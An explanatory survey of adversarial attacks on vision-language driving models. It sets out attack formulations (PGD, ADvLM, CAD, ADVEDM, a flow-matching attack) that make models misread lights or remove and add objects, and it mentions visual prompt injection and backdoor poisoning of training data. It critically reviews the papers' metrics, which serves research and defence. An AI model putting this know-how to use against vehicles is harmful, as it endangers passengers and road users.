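# Adversarial attacks on the planning and dialogue of vision-language driving models

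## The driving model, the attacker and the measure of failure

An adversarial attack on a driving model is a deliberate change to its camera input, text input or training data that leads it to plan an unsafe manoeuvre or give passengers a false answer. A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text and produces text. A driving VLM is one trained or prompted to describe traffic scenes, choose manoeuvres and answer questions about driving. A vision-language-action model (VLA) outputs a path or control commands, sometimes with written reasoning.

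*DriveLM* (Sima, Renz and colleagues, 2023) gives the two main reasons engineers put language into a driving system. A model that has learned from web-scale images and text may cope better with situations that driving datasets lack, and a model that works in words can explain itself to people, which the paper notes is required by EU regulations. Both properties also give an attacker more targets, since a conventional planner has no sentences to corrupt or explanations to falsify.

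Researchers have known since 2013 that small, calculated changes to an image can make a neural network fail, but work on driving VLMs is much more recent. In *Visual Adversarial Attack on Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) describe their attack as the first built for these models. *Black-Box Adversarial Attack on Vision Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) followed with a version that needs no access to the target model. The papers share five authors, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than agreement between separate laboratories.

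### From the camera to the brake

*Dolphins* (Ma, Cao and colleagues, 2023) demonstrates its model with a car approaching a red light at a junction on a dark city street. The model identifies the red light and plans to stop until it turns green. Wang and colleagues open their paper with the opposite outcome, in which small changes to the image lead the model to treat a red light as green, and the car drives on into a collision.

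The camera frame goes first to an image encoder. In NVIDIA's Alpamayo, a preprocessor cuts the frame into patches of 14 × 14 pixels, and the encoder turns them into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent what the image shows. A distant traffic light may fill only one or two patches. Dolphins uses the encoder from CLIP, a model that gives an image and a matching caption similar embeddings.

These numbers then have to enter the language model, and designs differ in how they do it. Dolphins has a connecting module that condenses the visual features, plus extra layers inside the language model through which the text can draw on them. Alpamayo places the image embeddings in the same sequence as the words. The question or instruction ("What should the car do next?") arrives by a separate route: a tokenizer splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The language model processes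 images and text together and produces output tokens. In the notation of Wang and colleagues, slightly simplified, the whole system is

y = f(x, t) = f_out( f_lang( f_img(x), f_text(t) ) )

where x is the image or video, t the text and y the response. The last component, f_out, depends on the job. For a question, it decodes the tokens into a sentence such as "Stop and wait for the green light". For driving, an adapter converts them into waypoints, the positions the car should pass through over the next few seconds, and a controller turns the waypoints into brake, throttle and steering. The planning stage is the step that ends in a manoeuvre, path or command; the dialogue stage takes in passengers' words and produces answers or explanations for them. One language model can serve both.

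Sima and colleagues see it as an advantage that a VLM is differentiable end to end, meaning that a developer can calculate how a small change anywhere in the model would alter the output. Training depends on this calculation, and so does the standard attack, which carries it back to the pixels.

Many driving VLMs break the decision into perception (what is there), prediction (what it will do next) and planning (what the car should do). Sima and colleagues' DriveLM-Agent makes this chain explicit and adds two steps. The behaviour step picks one of five speed classes and one of five steering classes, and the motion step writes out coordinates. At the red light, perception might produce "traffic light ahead, red", prediction "the crossing cars will enter the junction", and planning "brake". The software pastes earlier answers into later questions after the label "Context:", so if the perception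 answer is wrongly "green", every later question that includes that answer also contains the error.

The model can recover from an early error because it still has the image when it answers later questions. When Sima and colleagues tested their model on unfamiliar recordings from Waymo, they saw sensible prediction and planning answers despite imperfect perception. Their figures suggest that performance also depends on which earlier answers the model receives. On the nuScenes dataset of recorded drives, the model chose the right behaviour in 61.45% of cases with no earlier answers, 50.43% with only the final planning answer, and 57.49% with all of them. On the Waymo recordings, it did so in 35.70%, 34.62% and 39.73% of cases, respectively. The model did worst on both datasets when it received only the final planning answer, plausibly because there were no other answers to offset a mistake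 in that one, though Sima and colleagues did not test that explanation.

They also tested this more directly by replacing the model's own earlier answers with the correct ones. The scores that ChatGPT gave to the model's perception, prediction and planning answers rose only from 72.51 to 72.94 on nuScenes and from 81.78 to 83.13 on simulated drives. Ordinary mistakes early in the chain therefore did little harm to the later answers, but an attacker can do more. Wang and colleagues argue that a perception error alone may weaken before it reaches the plan, so they compute their perturbations to fit a false account that is consistent at every step, from the object seen to the action taken.

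### Dolphins, DriveLM, LMDrive and Alpamayo

Most of the attack literature returns to a handful of systems, and the form of their output decides what counts as damage.

Dolphins answers questions about driving video, proposes manoeuvres, and can predict the car's speed and turn angle for the next second from recent control signals. Ma and colleagues present it as a conversational assistant that complements an existing driving system. They show it revising an answer after a user points out a mistake, which is useful when the user is right. In one case, it withdraws an unnecessary decision to give way in a narrow street. Responses took 1.34 seconds on average on an NVIDIA A100 data-centre chip, and a car at 50 km/h travels about 19 metres in that time.

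DriveLM is the name of a task, a dataset and a model. The dataset links questions and answers in a graph, with an average of 91.4 pairs for each annotated nuScenes frame. The model in the original paper, DriveLM-Agent, is built on BLIP-2, a general VLM, and processes 0.16 frames per second. Wang and colleagues say the DriveLM they attacked is based on LLaMA, a different language model. Sima and colleagues mention a LLaMA-based variant of their own, which Wang and colleagues may have used. A score labelled "DriveLM" is therefore not necessarily a score for DriveLM-Agent.

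*LMDrive* (2023) describes a model that takes a spoken-style instruction along with camera and LiDAR (laser-ranging) data and directly outputs control signals, which move the car in a simulator. The text input influences the controls by design, so that passengers can warn the car in plain language about, for instance, a small object its sensors have missed.

Alpamayo, from NVIDIA, is a VLA that writes its reasoning and then produces a path. Jeon, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Latency Analysis and Optimization of Alpamayo 1 via Efficient Trajectory Generation*, used the released code to work out how it operates. The model receives the four most recent images from each of four cameras, a text prompt, and the car's own positions over the past 1.6 seconds. Its language component writes a short piece of reasoning. A separate path generator then starts from a random sequence of accelerations and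 curvatures and refines it over ten passes, ending with 64 pairs that describe the next 6.4 seconds. The path generator uses the internal states that the language component stored while processing the images, the prompt and its own reasoning, rather than receiving a written plan. Experiments are needed to determine how much the written reasoning affects the path.

Dolphins, DriveLM and LMDrive are research models, while Alpamayo is closer to industry. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), NVIDIA's paper on the model, credits one person with leading end-to-end development "on the production side" and three with on-vehicle tests and profiling. These credits establish work in real vehicles and some link to a production effort, but not that customers drive with the model. *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (Kim, Son and colleagues, 2026), which studies the later Alpamayo 1.5, still calls its computing load a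 critical challenge for real-time deployment. In their work on attacks, Wang and colleagues leave commercial driving systems to future work. As of late 2026, these papers support the claim that developers have tested such models on vehicles, and little beyond that. Whether a particular car on sale runs such a model has to be checked in its maker's documentation, since results on Dolphins cannot show it.

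### The perturbation and its budget

An adversarial perturbation is a change to an input that an attacker computes to make a model fail. Write δ for the change to the image. The attacker looks for a δ such that

f(x + δ, t) is a wrong or unsafe response, subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

The attack leaves the text t unchanged. The norm ‖δ‖∞ is the largest change to any single pixel value, and the perturbation budget ε limits it. Wang and colleagues count a response as wrong if it contradicts the facts of the scene or breaks the rules of the road.

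Both attack papers set ε = 0.1 on a scale where 1 is the full brightness range. Digital images usually store brightness in steps from 0 to 255, so this budget allows each pixel to change by about 25 levels in either direction (0.1 × 255 = 25.5). A pixel at level 120 could end up anywhere from 95 to 145. Wang and colleagues call perturbations within this budget imperceptible. That seems generous, because ε limits the size of the change rather than its visibility, and a shift of 25 levels can show up as grain in an evenly coloured sky. Their dataset of attacked images uses smaller values of ε, from 0.02 to 0.08.

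The attacker uses gradients to find δ. For each pixel, the gradient shows whether making it slightly brighter or darker would push the model towards the wrong response, and how strongly. The attacker changes every pixel slightly in the harmful direction, recalculates the gradients, and repeats. If a pixel's total change exceeds the budget, the procedure reduces it to the limit. The one-step version is called FGSM (fast gradient sign method) and the repeated version PGD (projected gradient descent). The driving papers use both as baselines.

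Zhang and colleagues take 50 steps of 0.004 each, or about one brightness level per step. A pixel can therefore use its whole budget of ε = 0.1 in 25 steps, which leaves another 25 in which the change can be reversed. They chose these values because the effect levelled off around them. Wang and colleagues take 160 steps and add momentum, which carries part of the previous direction into the next step so that the search is less likely to get stuck.

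A perturbation that works on one frame with one question can easily fail on the road, because a driver may say "turn left at the intersection" or "turn left ahead", and the view shifts as the car moves. Zhang and colleagues therefore compute a single δ against several phrasings of the same instruction and several views of the same scene. This makes the attacker's task harder than the one in the single-image formula.

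### What the attacker must know and reach

An attacker's knowledge of the model is separate from their access to its inputs. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the target model's weights and can compute its gradients. In a black-box attack, the attacker doesn't have the weights, and either queries the target or computes the attack on another model, called the surrogate. An attacker who uses a surrogate hopes for transfer, which means that the same perturbation also works on the target. Wang and colleagues rely on transfer because they consider it impractical to query a car's model repeatedly, since the model runs in real time and outsiders have little access to it. When a developer publishes a model's weights, as research groups often do, an attacker can download them and mount a white-box attack.

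An attacker who can write into the camera's data stream has the finest control, because they can set every pixel and the ε budget applies exactly. Gaining that access is difficult. Wang and colleagues suggest that an attacker could place an interfering device on the sensor or break into the software that handles the images. Both routes require access to the individual car, and someone with that much access may have simpler ways to cause a crash. Zhang and colleagues defend the assumption by arguing that tampering with the camera's input is easier than reaching the internals of the language component. Attacks on the data stream are best taken as a worst-case test of how the model behaves when an adversary controls everything it receives from the camera.

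An attacker can use objects on the street instead of touching the car. The usual method is an adversarial patch, a confined pattern that the attacker computes, prints and places on something like a traffic sign or a billboard. The attacker has to reach a spot that the car will pass, and has to anticipate distance, viewing angle and light. When Wang and colleagues made patches for a stop sign and an obstacle vehicle, they limited the patches' size but not the change in brightness. Such patches can be conspicuous, so results for ε = 0.1 do not carry over to them. An attacker can also put plain words on a sign in the hope that the model obeys them as an instruction, which researchers call visual prompt injection. This requires a guess at how the model treats written text, but it does not require gradients.

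An attacker can use the text or speech channel if they can get words to the model, either as a passenger or, in principle, by controlling a message that the car passes to it. They may need only ordinary language and no knowledge of the model's weights. What they can change depends on the system. In LMDrive, the instruction affects how the car is controlled, while in Dolphins a user's remark can change an answer. In the Alpamayo code that Jeon and colleagues describe, developers wrote both parts of the prompt in advance, so a passenger can't change it unless a carmaker adds a way to do so. The two visual attack papers hold the text fixed or vary only its phrasing, so their results don't cover hostile passengers.

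An attacker who tampers with the training data acts months before the attack takes effect on the road. The aim is usually a backdoor, a behavior that stays dormant until a chosen trigger appears in the scene. The attacker has to get altered examples into a dataset, or alter weights that others will download, and has to know enough about the training process to expect the model to learn the behavior. Driving datasets offer some openings. ChatGPT generated about 11,000 of the 32,000 training examples for Dolphins. For the nuScenes part of DriveLM, inspectors examined ten percent of each batch in several rounds and sent the batch back if too many answers were poor. This guards against careless annotators, but a few planted examples in a large batch could pass, since the sample may miss them and a few bad answers would not fail the batch. Nobody has reported such tampering in these datasets.

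### Scoring the damage

Every measure depends on whether the test is open-loop or closed-loop. In an open-loop test, researchers feed the model recorded scenes, and its output has no effect on what it receives next, even if it decides to run a red light. In a closed-loop test, the output moves the vehicle, usually in a simulator, and so changes the next frame. An error can then grow, as the car drifts towards the kerb and each view becomes stranger, or it can disappear if the model decides correctly on the next frame. Some models are too slow for closed-loop tests. The CARLA simulator requires 20 decisions a second, and Sima and colleagues did not run DriveLM-Agent there because it processes 0.16 frames a second.

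The simplest measure of failure scores the model's answers against reference answers, and a successful attack lowers that score. The Dolphins benchmark averages scores across six categories: weather, traffic, time of day, scene, objects and detailed description. DriveLM's score combines accuracy on questions with definite answers, object matching, similarity of wording and a language model's ratings.

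Before any attack, Wang and colleagues recorded modest scores of 44.88 for Dolphins and 53.55 for DriveLM, on scales that run to 100. The percentage drops in the two attack papers are not comparable because they are calculated differently. Wang and colleagues report a fall from 44.88 to 34.67 as 22.75%, a proportion of the original score. Zhang and colleagues report a fall from 56.55 to 39.58 as 16.97%, which is the difference in points. As a proportion of the original score, that fall would be 30%.

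The quality of a model's wording should count for little in these totals. Zhang and colleagues point out that an attacked model that stays fluent may be more dangerous, because its driver takes longer to notice that something is wrong. They report a second total that gives the language score less weight.

**Scores from a language model as judge.** For open questions, researchers give a system such as ChatGPT the question, the reference answer and the model's answer, and ask for a score. This captures meaning better than counting shared words, but the scale is hard to interpret. On nuScenes questions, BLIP-2 without driving training scored 42.97, against 71.39 for the model trained on them. Its score fell from 45.21 to 41.10 when Sima and colleagues replaced its earlier answers with correct ones. A drop of a few points under attack could therefore be partly noise in the judge's scoring. The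 score also doesn't distinguish a wrong colour for a parked van from a wrong colour for the traffic light.

**Attack success rate (ASR)** is the share of trials that meet a study's own definition of a successful attack. One study may count any departure from the intended route and another only collisions, so their percentages describe different events. ASR also needs to be reported alongside the failure rate without an attack. When Wang and colleagues drove small robotic vehicles around a test track, five of 18 runs failed without patches and 16 of 18 failed with them. Reporting the latter as an 89% success rate would attribute to the attack failures that were already occurring without it.

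**Path error.** For models that output a path, researchers measure how far it lies from the path in the recording. The average displacement error over N waypoints is

ADE = (1/N) Σ ‖p̂ᵢ − pᵢ‖

where p̂ᵢ is the predicted position, pᵢ the recorded one, and the result is in metres. The final displacement error uses the last waypoint alone. On nuScenes the best version of DriveLM-Agent had an average error of 1.39 metres. Sima and colleagues also scored a crude baseline that ignores the camera and outputs the average training path for "turn left", "turn right" or "go straight"; it came to 4.57 metres. That gives a rough yardstick on the same data: an attack that pushes the error to four or five metres has made the camera about worthless to the planner.

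A large path error is not always dangerous, since a model that slows down earlier than the human driver did also departs from the recording. A small error can also hide dangerous driving. Sima and colleagues warn that a model can achieve low errors on existing benchmarks using only the car's own recent motion. A model such as Alpamayo, which receives that motion as an input, could therefore keep a fairly low path error under a camera attack by carrying on as before, even when it should stop for a red light.

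**Driving score.** CARLA's leaderboard, a public set of driving tests in the simulator, combines progress and conduct:

driving score = route completion × infraction score

Route completion is the percentage of the route that the car covers. The infraction score equals 1 for a clean drive and decreases with offences such as collisions and running red lights. The driving score is the product of the two, so a car that covers 60% of its route with an infraction score of 0.8 has a driving score of 48. In Wang and colleagues' tests, LMDrive without any attack averaged 59.32% route completion, an infraction score of 0.86 and a driving score of 49.29. (The first two averages multiply to about 51, because an average of products differs from a product of averages.) An attack can lower the driving score by making the car crash or by making it stop halfway. Only the crash is a safety failure in the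 ordinary sense, so route completion and the infraction score need to be read separately. Zhang and colleagues also report separate figures for collisions with vehicles, collisions with fixed objects, red-light violations and departures from the road, which show what kind of harm an attack does. All these figures come from simulation, so they don't establish how much of the danger would carry over to a real car.

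## Altered camera images that change the driving decision

A perturbation that PGD computes for one frame and one question works well on that pair, but Zhang and colleagues showed that it can lose most of its effect when the question is reworded. With full access to DriveLM, PGD lowered the model's score from 56.55 to 42.49. When they asked each question in five equivalent wordings and averaged the results, the attack lowered the score by only 1.67 points.

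This is likely because the language model combines the image embeddings with the tokens of the question, so the most harmful change to a pixel depends partly on those tokens. Two phrasings of the same instruction give different gradients, and noise computed for one phrasing may have little effect with the other. Motion causes a similar problem because the noise stays at fixed pixel positions while a traffic light grows and drifts across the frame. Noise computed for the light may cover a building a second later.

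Even an attack that survives both may not change the plan. A model that misclassifies a red light as green may still detect the cars crossing the junction and plan to brake. Wang and colleagues point out that an attacker also cannot simply aim for a drastic manoeuvre. Whether a plan is harmful depends on the scene. A sharp turn is dangerous on an ordinary stretch of road, but it may be the best choice when a pedestrian steps into the lane.

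### ADvLM: one perturbation for many wordings and views

Zhang and colleagues designed their attack, ADvLM, to work despite changes in wording and motion. Their claim to be first needs some qualification. *Transferable Spatial Temporal Coherence Adversarial Attack on Black-Box Vision Language Models* (Bin Jahlan, Alhothali and Alhothali, 2026) lists two earlier attacks on VLMs in traffic scenes, one based on written text and one that combines perturbations with deceptive text patches. It credits ADvLM with being the first to deal explicitly with paraphrased prompts and shifting viewpoints.

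The attacker begins with the wording. GPT-4V, a general VLM, rewrites the original prompt t into several variants tᵢ, and each variant receives a penalty:

B(t, tᵢ) = SE(tᵢ) + β · (1 − cos(Φ(t), Φ(tᵢ)))

SE is semantic entropy, which is low when a model's repeated answers agree in meaning. Φ converts a sentence into an embedding, cos measures how closely two embeddings point in the same direction, and β balances the two terms. The attacker keeps the variants with the lowest penalties as a prompt library. Zhang and colleagues want the prompts in the library to vary in wording but keep the same meaning. However, the second term as printed penalises distance from the original, which favours close paraphrases. Any variety therefore has to come from GPT-4V.

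The attack next selects frames using attention maps, which show how heavily the model draws on each part of an image. From the longest Dolphins scene, which has 16 frames, it selects six. It starts with the first frame, then repeatedly adds the frame whose attention map least resembles the average map of those already chosen. If the model relies on the traffic light in most frames but on a turning van in one, the attack is likely to select the frame with the van early. The selected frames together cover most of what the model uses in the scene.

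Finally, the attacker computes a single δ against the library and the frames together. Let y* be the undesired answer, V the visual input, T(V) the same input after artificial changes of perspective, and v the selected frames. In slightly simplified notation, the two losses are

L_image = − Σᵢ log p(y* | T(V) + δ, tᵢ)

L_scene = − Σᵥ Σᵢ log p(y* | v + δ, tᵢ)

Each loss falls as the model assigns a higher probability to the undesired answer. The first makes δ hold up when the viewpoint shifts, and the second makes it hold up across the selected frames. Both add up the results for all the wordings in the library. The attack minimises

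L_attack = (1 − λ) · L_image + λ · L_scene, with λ = 0.4

Zhang and colleagues tested values of λ from 0.1 to 0.9 on Dolphins and found that 0.4 did the most damage overall, although 0.6 did the most damage on questions about the time of day.

In the white-box, open-loop test, ADvLM lowered DriveLM's score from 56.55 to 39.58 and Dolphins' from 42.63 to 32.99. Plain PGD produced most of the same drop. It lowered Dolphins' score to 33.60, within 0.61 points of ADvLM's result, and did more damage than ADvLM on questions about traffic and time of day. On DriveLM the gap was 2.91 points. One-step FGSM barely changed DriveLM's score and raised Dolphins' by about a point. Two attacks from the general VLM literature, AttackVLM and AnyAttack, also had little effect, but as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge, they were designed for attackers without access to the weights.

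The extra components matter more when the wording of the questions changes. The table gives DriveLM's score, averaged over one, three or five wordings of each question, with the drop in brackets.

| Wordings per question | No attack | PGD | ADvLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56.55 | 42.49 (14.06) | 39.58 (16.97) |
| 3 | 56.79 | 49.14 (7.65) | 44.78 (12.01) |
| 5 | 57.16 | 55.49 (1.67) | 50.54 (6.62) |

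For ADvLM with three wordings, the paper reports a drop of 11.01, but the difference between its scores is 12.01. With five wordings, ADvLM keeps 39% of its original effect, while PGD keeps 12%. The prompt library helps ADvLM a good deal, but rewording still removes more than half of the attack's damage, even though ADvLM was designed to withstand rewording.

These averages need some caution. If the five wordings included the three, the other two would have averaged about 65 under PGD and about 58 without an attack. Noise computed to harm the model is unlikely to help it that much, so the sets of wordings probably differ, or the scoring is noisy. The averages also don't separate wordings used to compute δ from wordings new to the attack, and only the new ones would show how well the attack works on a passenger's own phrasing.

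Expanding ADvLM's prompt library from one prompt to three reduced Dolphins' score only slightly, from 33.99 to 33.03, and five prompts reduced it to 32.88. For DriveLM, the corresponding figures are 57.14, 52.38 and 50.0. Zhang and colleagues label 57.14 and 52.38 as final scores, but 52.38 is the accuracy figure in their main results, so all three are probably accuracy figures. Leaving out the changes of perspective weakened the attack by 2.12% on average.

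The value of frame selection is harder to judge. DriveLM takes single images, so frame selection cannot explain its large drop. For Dolphins, Zhang and colleagues report that six frames worked best, lowering the score to 39.54, compared with 42.31 for four and 41.67 for eight. But their white-box attack with six frames had lowered it to 32.99. The 39.54 matches their result for a perturbation computed on another model, so the comparison may come from that setting and is weak evidence about the white-box attack.

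Before the attack, DriveLM's attention maps were about 88% similar when either the wording or the viewpoint changed. An attacker can exploit this stability, since noise in a region that matters for one wording probably lies in a region that matters for the next. Under attack, the two similarity figures fell to 27% and 15%.

### Attacking the change between frames

ADvLM finds noise that works on several frames of a video. Bin Jahlan and colleagues try to disrupt the relation between consecutive frames. A model that loses track of this relation might conclude that a pedestrian crossed after a vehicle stopped, when the pedestrian crossed before it stopped.

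The first stage of the attack picks the 60 frames that best match a set of captions, uses an object detector to mark the cars, people and other objects in them, and perturbs only the marked areas. The second stage compares the marks in neighbouring frames to find where something has moved, then alters the pixels there to make a video encoder's features for successive frames less alike. The perturbation budgets are 32/255 for the first stage and 16/255 for the second, or about 0.125 and 0.063 on the scale used here.

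On Dolphins, the second stage added little. The first stage alone succeeded on 46.9% of 800 dashcam videos from the BDD100K dataset, and the full attack succeeded on 46.2%. On 85 nuScenes scenes, adding the second stage raised the rate from 37.6% to 47.1%, a difference of eight scenes. Two general-purpose video models were much more sensitive to the second stage.

The definition of success makes these rates hard to interpret. Bin Jahlan and colleagues count an attack as successful when the descriptions before and after it share less than half their words. In one of their examples, Dolphins first describes a car that moves forward and comes to a stop, and after the attack a car that simply drives on. That difference would matter to a planner, but a paraphrase with the same meaning can also count as a success. They ran each video once clean and once attacked, so the figures don't show how often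 harmless random noise of the same size would have changed the wording just as much. The measure also misses attacks that change only one crucial word, such as "red" to "green", because most of the words stay the same. An ASR of 47% therefore measures how often the wording changed a lot, not how often the description became misleading or the decision unsafe.

### CAD: from a wrong plan back to a false perception

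Wang and colleagues address errors that fade before they reach the plan. Their attack, CAD, works backward from a wrong plan chosen by the attacker. The attacker asks another VLM, GPT-4o in their experiments, what would have to be true in the scene for that plan to make sense, and the answer describes a false prediction. The attacker then asks what perception would lead to this prediction, and joins the pieces into one text.

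For example, a car might approach a red light while other cars cross the junction. The wrong plan is "continue through the junction". A prediction that would justify it is "no vehicle will cross our path", and a perception that would justify the prediction is "the light is green and the junction is clear". The wording is illustrative, but the order of the steps comes from Wang and colleagues. The resulting text ŷ is a false account of the scene in which every part supports the plan.

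The attacker now has to get this account into the image without access to the driving model. CAD uses CLIP's image encoder E_v and text encoder E_t, whose embeddings lie in a shared space. The first loss pulls the altered image towards the false text:

L_l = 1 − cos(E_v(x + δ), E_t(ŷ))

A second loss concerns the safety of the whole scene. CLIP compares the image with two descriptions, "A safe driving scenario" and "An unsafe driving scenario", and converts the similarities into two probabilities that add up to 1. The attacker notes which description fits the clean image better and tries to reverse the result:

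L_h = − log p(description that fitted worse) + log p(description that fitted better)

Both probabilities are for the altered image. Wang and colleagues chose to reverse the model's judgement of each scene rather than push every image towards "unsafe". The reversal makes a dangerous scene seem safe and a harmless one seem dangerous. The second error might make the car brake unnecessarily.

The third loss pushes the altered image away from the clean one in CLIP's space, whatever the direction:

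L_d = cos(E_v(x + δ), E_v(x))

CAD minimises a weighted sum of the three:

L_adv = 0.75 · L_l + 0.05 · L_h + 0.75 · L_d

Invented numbers for the red-light scene show how the attack lowers the weighted sum. Suppose the clean image has a similarity of 0.20 with the false text, so L_l is 0.80. CLIP gives "unsafe" a probability of 0.8 and "safe" 0.2, so L_h is −log 0.2 + log 0.8, or 1.39. L_d, the similarity with the clean image, is 1 because the image has not changed yet. The weighted total is 1.42. After the attack, suppose the similarity with the false text is 0.32, the probabilities are 0.7 for "safe" and 0.3 for "unsafe", and the similarity with the clean image is 0.60. L_l is now 0.68, L_h is −0.85 and L_d is 0.60, which gives a weighted total of 0.92. The attack has kept every pixel change within the budget, but in CLIP's embedding space the image is now closer to a description of a clear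 junction with a green light.

The example also shows two limits of the design. The third loss can't make the first change to the image, because at δ = 0 the similarity is at its maximum and its gradient is zero, so the other losses or a random starting point must do so. The first two losses push the image in the same direction only if CLIP rates the clean scene as unsafe. If it rates the red-light scene as safe, perhaps because the waiting car is in no danger, the reversal pushes the image towards "unsafe" while the false text pushes it towards a clear road.

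In the open-loop tests, CAD lowered Dolphins' score from 44.88 to 34.67 and DriveLM's from 53.55 to 46.32. Wang and colleagues ran each experiment three times, and the spread was about one point for Dolphins and less for DriveLM, so variation between runs does not explain either drop. The best competing attack on Dolphins, AnyAttack, lowered the model's score to 38.42. Dolphins did worst on questions about objects, where its score fell from 30.24 to 16.67.

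The DriveLM totals in the two attack papers can't be compared directly because they are calculated differently. Wang and colleagues take a plain average of five measures. Zhang and colleagues use four, and their published numbers fit a weighting of 40% for ChatGPT's ratings and 20% for each of the other three. The individual measures are more informative than the totals.

| DriveLM measure | Under ADvLM (white-box) | Under CAD (black-box) |
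|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on definite questions | 71.43 → 52.38 | 70.00 → 70.00 |
| ChatGPT's rating | 66.60 → 43.73 | 69.77 → 68.87 |
| Object matching | 31.73 → 24.86 | 38.31 → 19.58 |
| Similarity of wording | 46.39 → 33.19 | 48.16 → 40.86 |
| ChatGPT's rating of answers in the wording test | not used | 41.54 → 32.31 |
| Total | 56.55 → 39.58 | 53.55 → 46.32 |

CAD did not change DriveLM's accuracy on definite questions and hardly changed ChatGPT's main rating. More than half of the drop in DriveLM's total score came from object matching. With Zhang and colleagues' weighting, CAD's drop would be 5.6 points, about a third of ADvLM's. A white-box attack like ADvLM should do more damage, but the two attacks also work differently. ADvLM raises the probability of a wrong answer to a given question, while CAD changes what the image resembles without determining how the model will answer. This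 may be why CAD lowered the object-matching score more than accuracy on definite questions.

These scores are weak evidence for the central idea behind CAD, that a consistent false account carries the error through to the plan, because none of the six Dolphins categories is a choice of manoeuvre. Wang and colleagues show examples in which the attacked model reasons inconsistently and plans badly, but the open-loop totals don't measure how often this happens. Their driving tests, in a simulator and with small vehicles, test the idea more directly.

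Wang and colleagues removed one loss at a time to measure how much each contributes to the attack, though only on Dolphins. The attack lost 19.66% of its performance on average without the false text, 15.22% without the push away from the clean image, and 13.94% without the safe/unsafe reversal. The false text, with its backwards reasoning, therefore contributes most. The push away from the clean image has nothing to do with driving, yet removing it hurt the attack slightly more than removing the safe/unsafe reversal, which was designed for traffic. Wang and colleagues draw the opposite conclusion about these two losses from their search for the best weights, but the averages don't support a firm ranking either way.

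### ADVEDM: removing or adding a single object

An attack can change a model's answer so much that it becomes useless to the attacker. *ADVEDM* (2025) gives an example from a junction where the light is green and a truck is ahead. Under an existing attack, the model describes a plate of fruit on a table with a cat nearby and answers that no driving decision can be made. Because this answer contains no manoeuvre, software that requires one can reject it and stop the car or ask the driver to take over.

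The paper's alternative attack changes whether the model perceives one chosen object and leaves the rest of the scene alone. The attacker needs access to the encoder that links images and text, but not to the language model behind it. This partial, or grey-box, access is realistic to the extent that developers take the encoder unchanged from a public release and fine-tune only the language model. Bin Jahlan and colleagues mistakenly attribute the attack's success on Dolphins to complete access to the target, when the attack uses only the encoder.

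There are two versions. To remove a truck, the attacker first compares the word "truck" with the embedding of every patch of the image and marks the 20% of patches that match best. The attack then minimises

0.5 · L_cls + 2 · L_p + 0.2 · L_fix

The first loss pushes the embedding of the whole image away from the word "truck". L_p makes the marked patches resemble blanked-out versions of themselves, so that the encoder detects nothing there. L_fix keeps the remaining patches close to their original values, weighting them by the attention they receive, which preserves the green light and the other cars.

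In the version that adds an object, such as a pedestrian, the attacker selects a mostly empty background area of 100 × 100 pixels and generates a separate picture of the object. The attack gives the area features like those of the picture. It also shifts the model's attention towards the area, because a model would otherwise tend to ignore an empty stretch of road. A picture works better than the word "pedestrian" because text and image embeddings occupy somewhat different parts of the shared space.

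Both versions ran for 500 steps with a budget of 8/255, or about 0.03, less than a third of the budget in the ADvLM and CAD experiments. (The paper's formula limits the overall length of the perturbation, but a budget of this size makes sense only as a limit on each pixel.) A larger budget would not necessarily work better, since on everyday photographs budgets of 12/255 or more also damaged the other objects in the scene, while 4/255 was too small to work reliably. In tests on the same kind of photographs without L_fix, the model's descriptions kept only 35 to 40% of the other objects.

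For the driving tests, the researchers took 100 images from each of two datasets and chose vehicles, pedestrians or traffic lights as targets. They counted an attack as successful only if the model produced a valid decision that fitted the altered scene. If the attack removed a truck, for instance, the model had to drive as though the road were clear.

| Attack | Dolphins benchmark: Dolphins | Dolphins benchmark: average of four models | DriveLM-nuScenes: Dolphins | DriveLM-nuScenes: average of four models |
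|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removing an object | 84% | 74.5% | 86% | 80.8% |
| Adding an object | 79% | 71.5% | 82% | 76.3% |
| PGD on the encoder | 18% | 17.3% | 23% | 19.5% |

The averages include three general-purpose models. With 100 images, each figure for Dolphins is uncertain by roughly plus or minus seven or eight points, so the results don't establish that removing an object is easier than adding one. The gap between *ADVEDM* and PGD is far too large to be chance, but much of it comes from how success was defined. PGD had no particular object to remove, and an answer about fruit and cats counted as a failure. When the researchers asked only whether the target object had disappeared from a description of an everyday photograph, or a new one had appeared, PGD succeeded in 73.9% of cases, about as often as *ADVEDM*'s two versions at 76.8% and 70.2%. However, the descriptions kept 19.2%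 of the remaining objects under PGD, compared with about 70% under *ADVEDM*.

The model's published reasoning at the junction shows how this precision affects its decisions. With no attack, the model identifies the green light, the truck ahead and the cars in the left lane, and recommends going straight at a safe speed and distance. When the attack removes the truck, the model still identifies the green light but detects no vehicle ahead and concludes that the car can accelerate. When the attack adds a pedestrian, the model recommends braking and waiting for the person to cross. Accelerating could cause a collision with the truck, while braking could cause a rear-end collision, or might only delay the car by a few seconds.

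A passenger who reads "the light is green and the road ahead is clear" can discover the error only by checking the road. The correct statement about the light may even increase the passenger's trust in the false one about the road. A format check doesn't catch the error either, because "accelerate" is a normal output. DriveLM's answers were more fluent under ADvLM than under PGD, with wording scores of 33.19 and 28.43, but the ADvLM score was still 13.20 points below the score without an attack. *ADVEDM* comes closer to producing an answer that looks entirely normal. However, its experiments used language models as judges, and nobody measured how long a human passenger would take to notice the error.

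*ADVEDM* works only on the digital image, so the attacker has to intercept the frame and alter it before it reaches the model. The researchers describe this as a limitation and leave a printed version for future work.

### When the output is a path

A VLA that outputs a path gives an attacker more freedom, because it may not produce any text where nonsense would be noticeable. If scrambled features make the path generator output a swerve, the controller still receives ordinary coordinates. Zeng, He and colleagues (2026) exploit this in *Adversarial Flow Matching for Imperceptible Attacks on End-to-End Autonomous Driving* by disturbing the model's internal features directly, without target text or a chosen object.

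Their attack alters the camera frame through a generative model instead of adding noise to the pixels. The model compresses the frame into a short code and works backwards to the random noise from which it could have produced that frame. The attacker slightly changes this starting noise and the rule that turns it back into an image. The new frame resembles the old one, without the grain that pixel noise can leave in an even sky. Two losses increase the difference between the features of the new frame and those of the original, one concentrating on the road area and the other on the parts that receive most attention. A third term keeps the compressed code statistically close to the original to keep the image coherent. Because the limits apply to the starting noise and the rule, this attack has no pixel budget ε to compare with the 0.1 of ADvLM and CAD.

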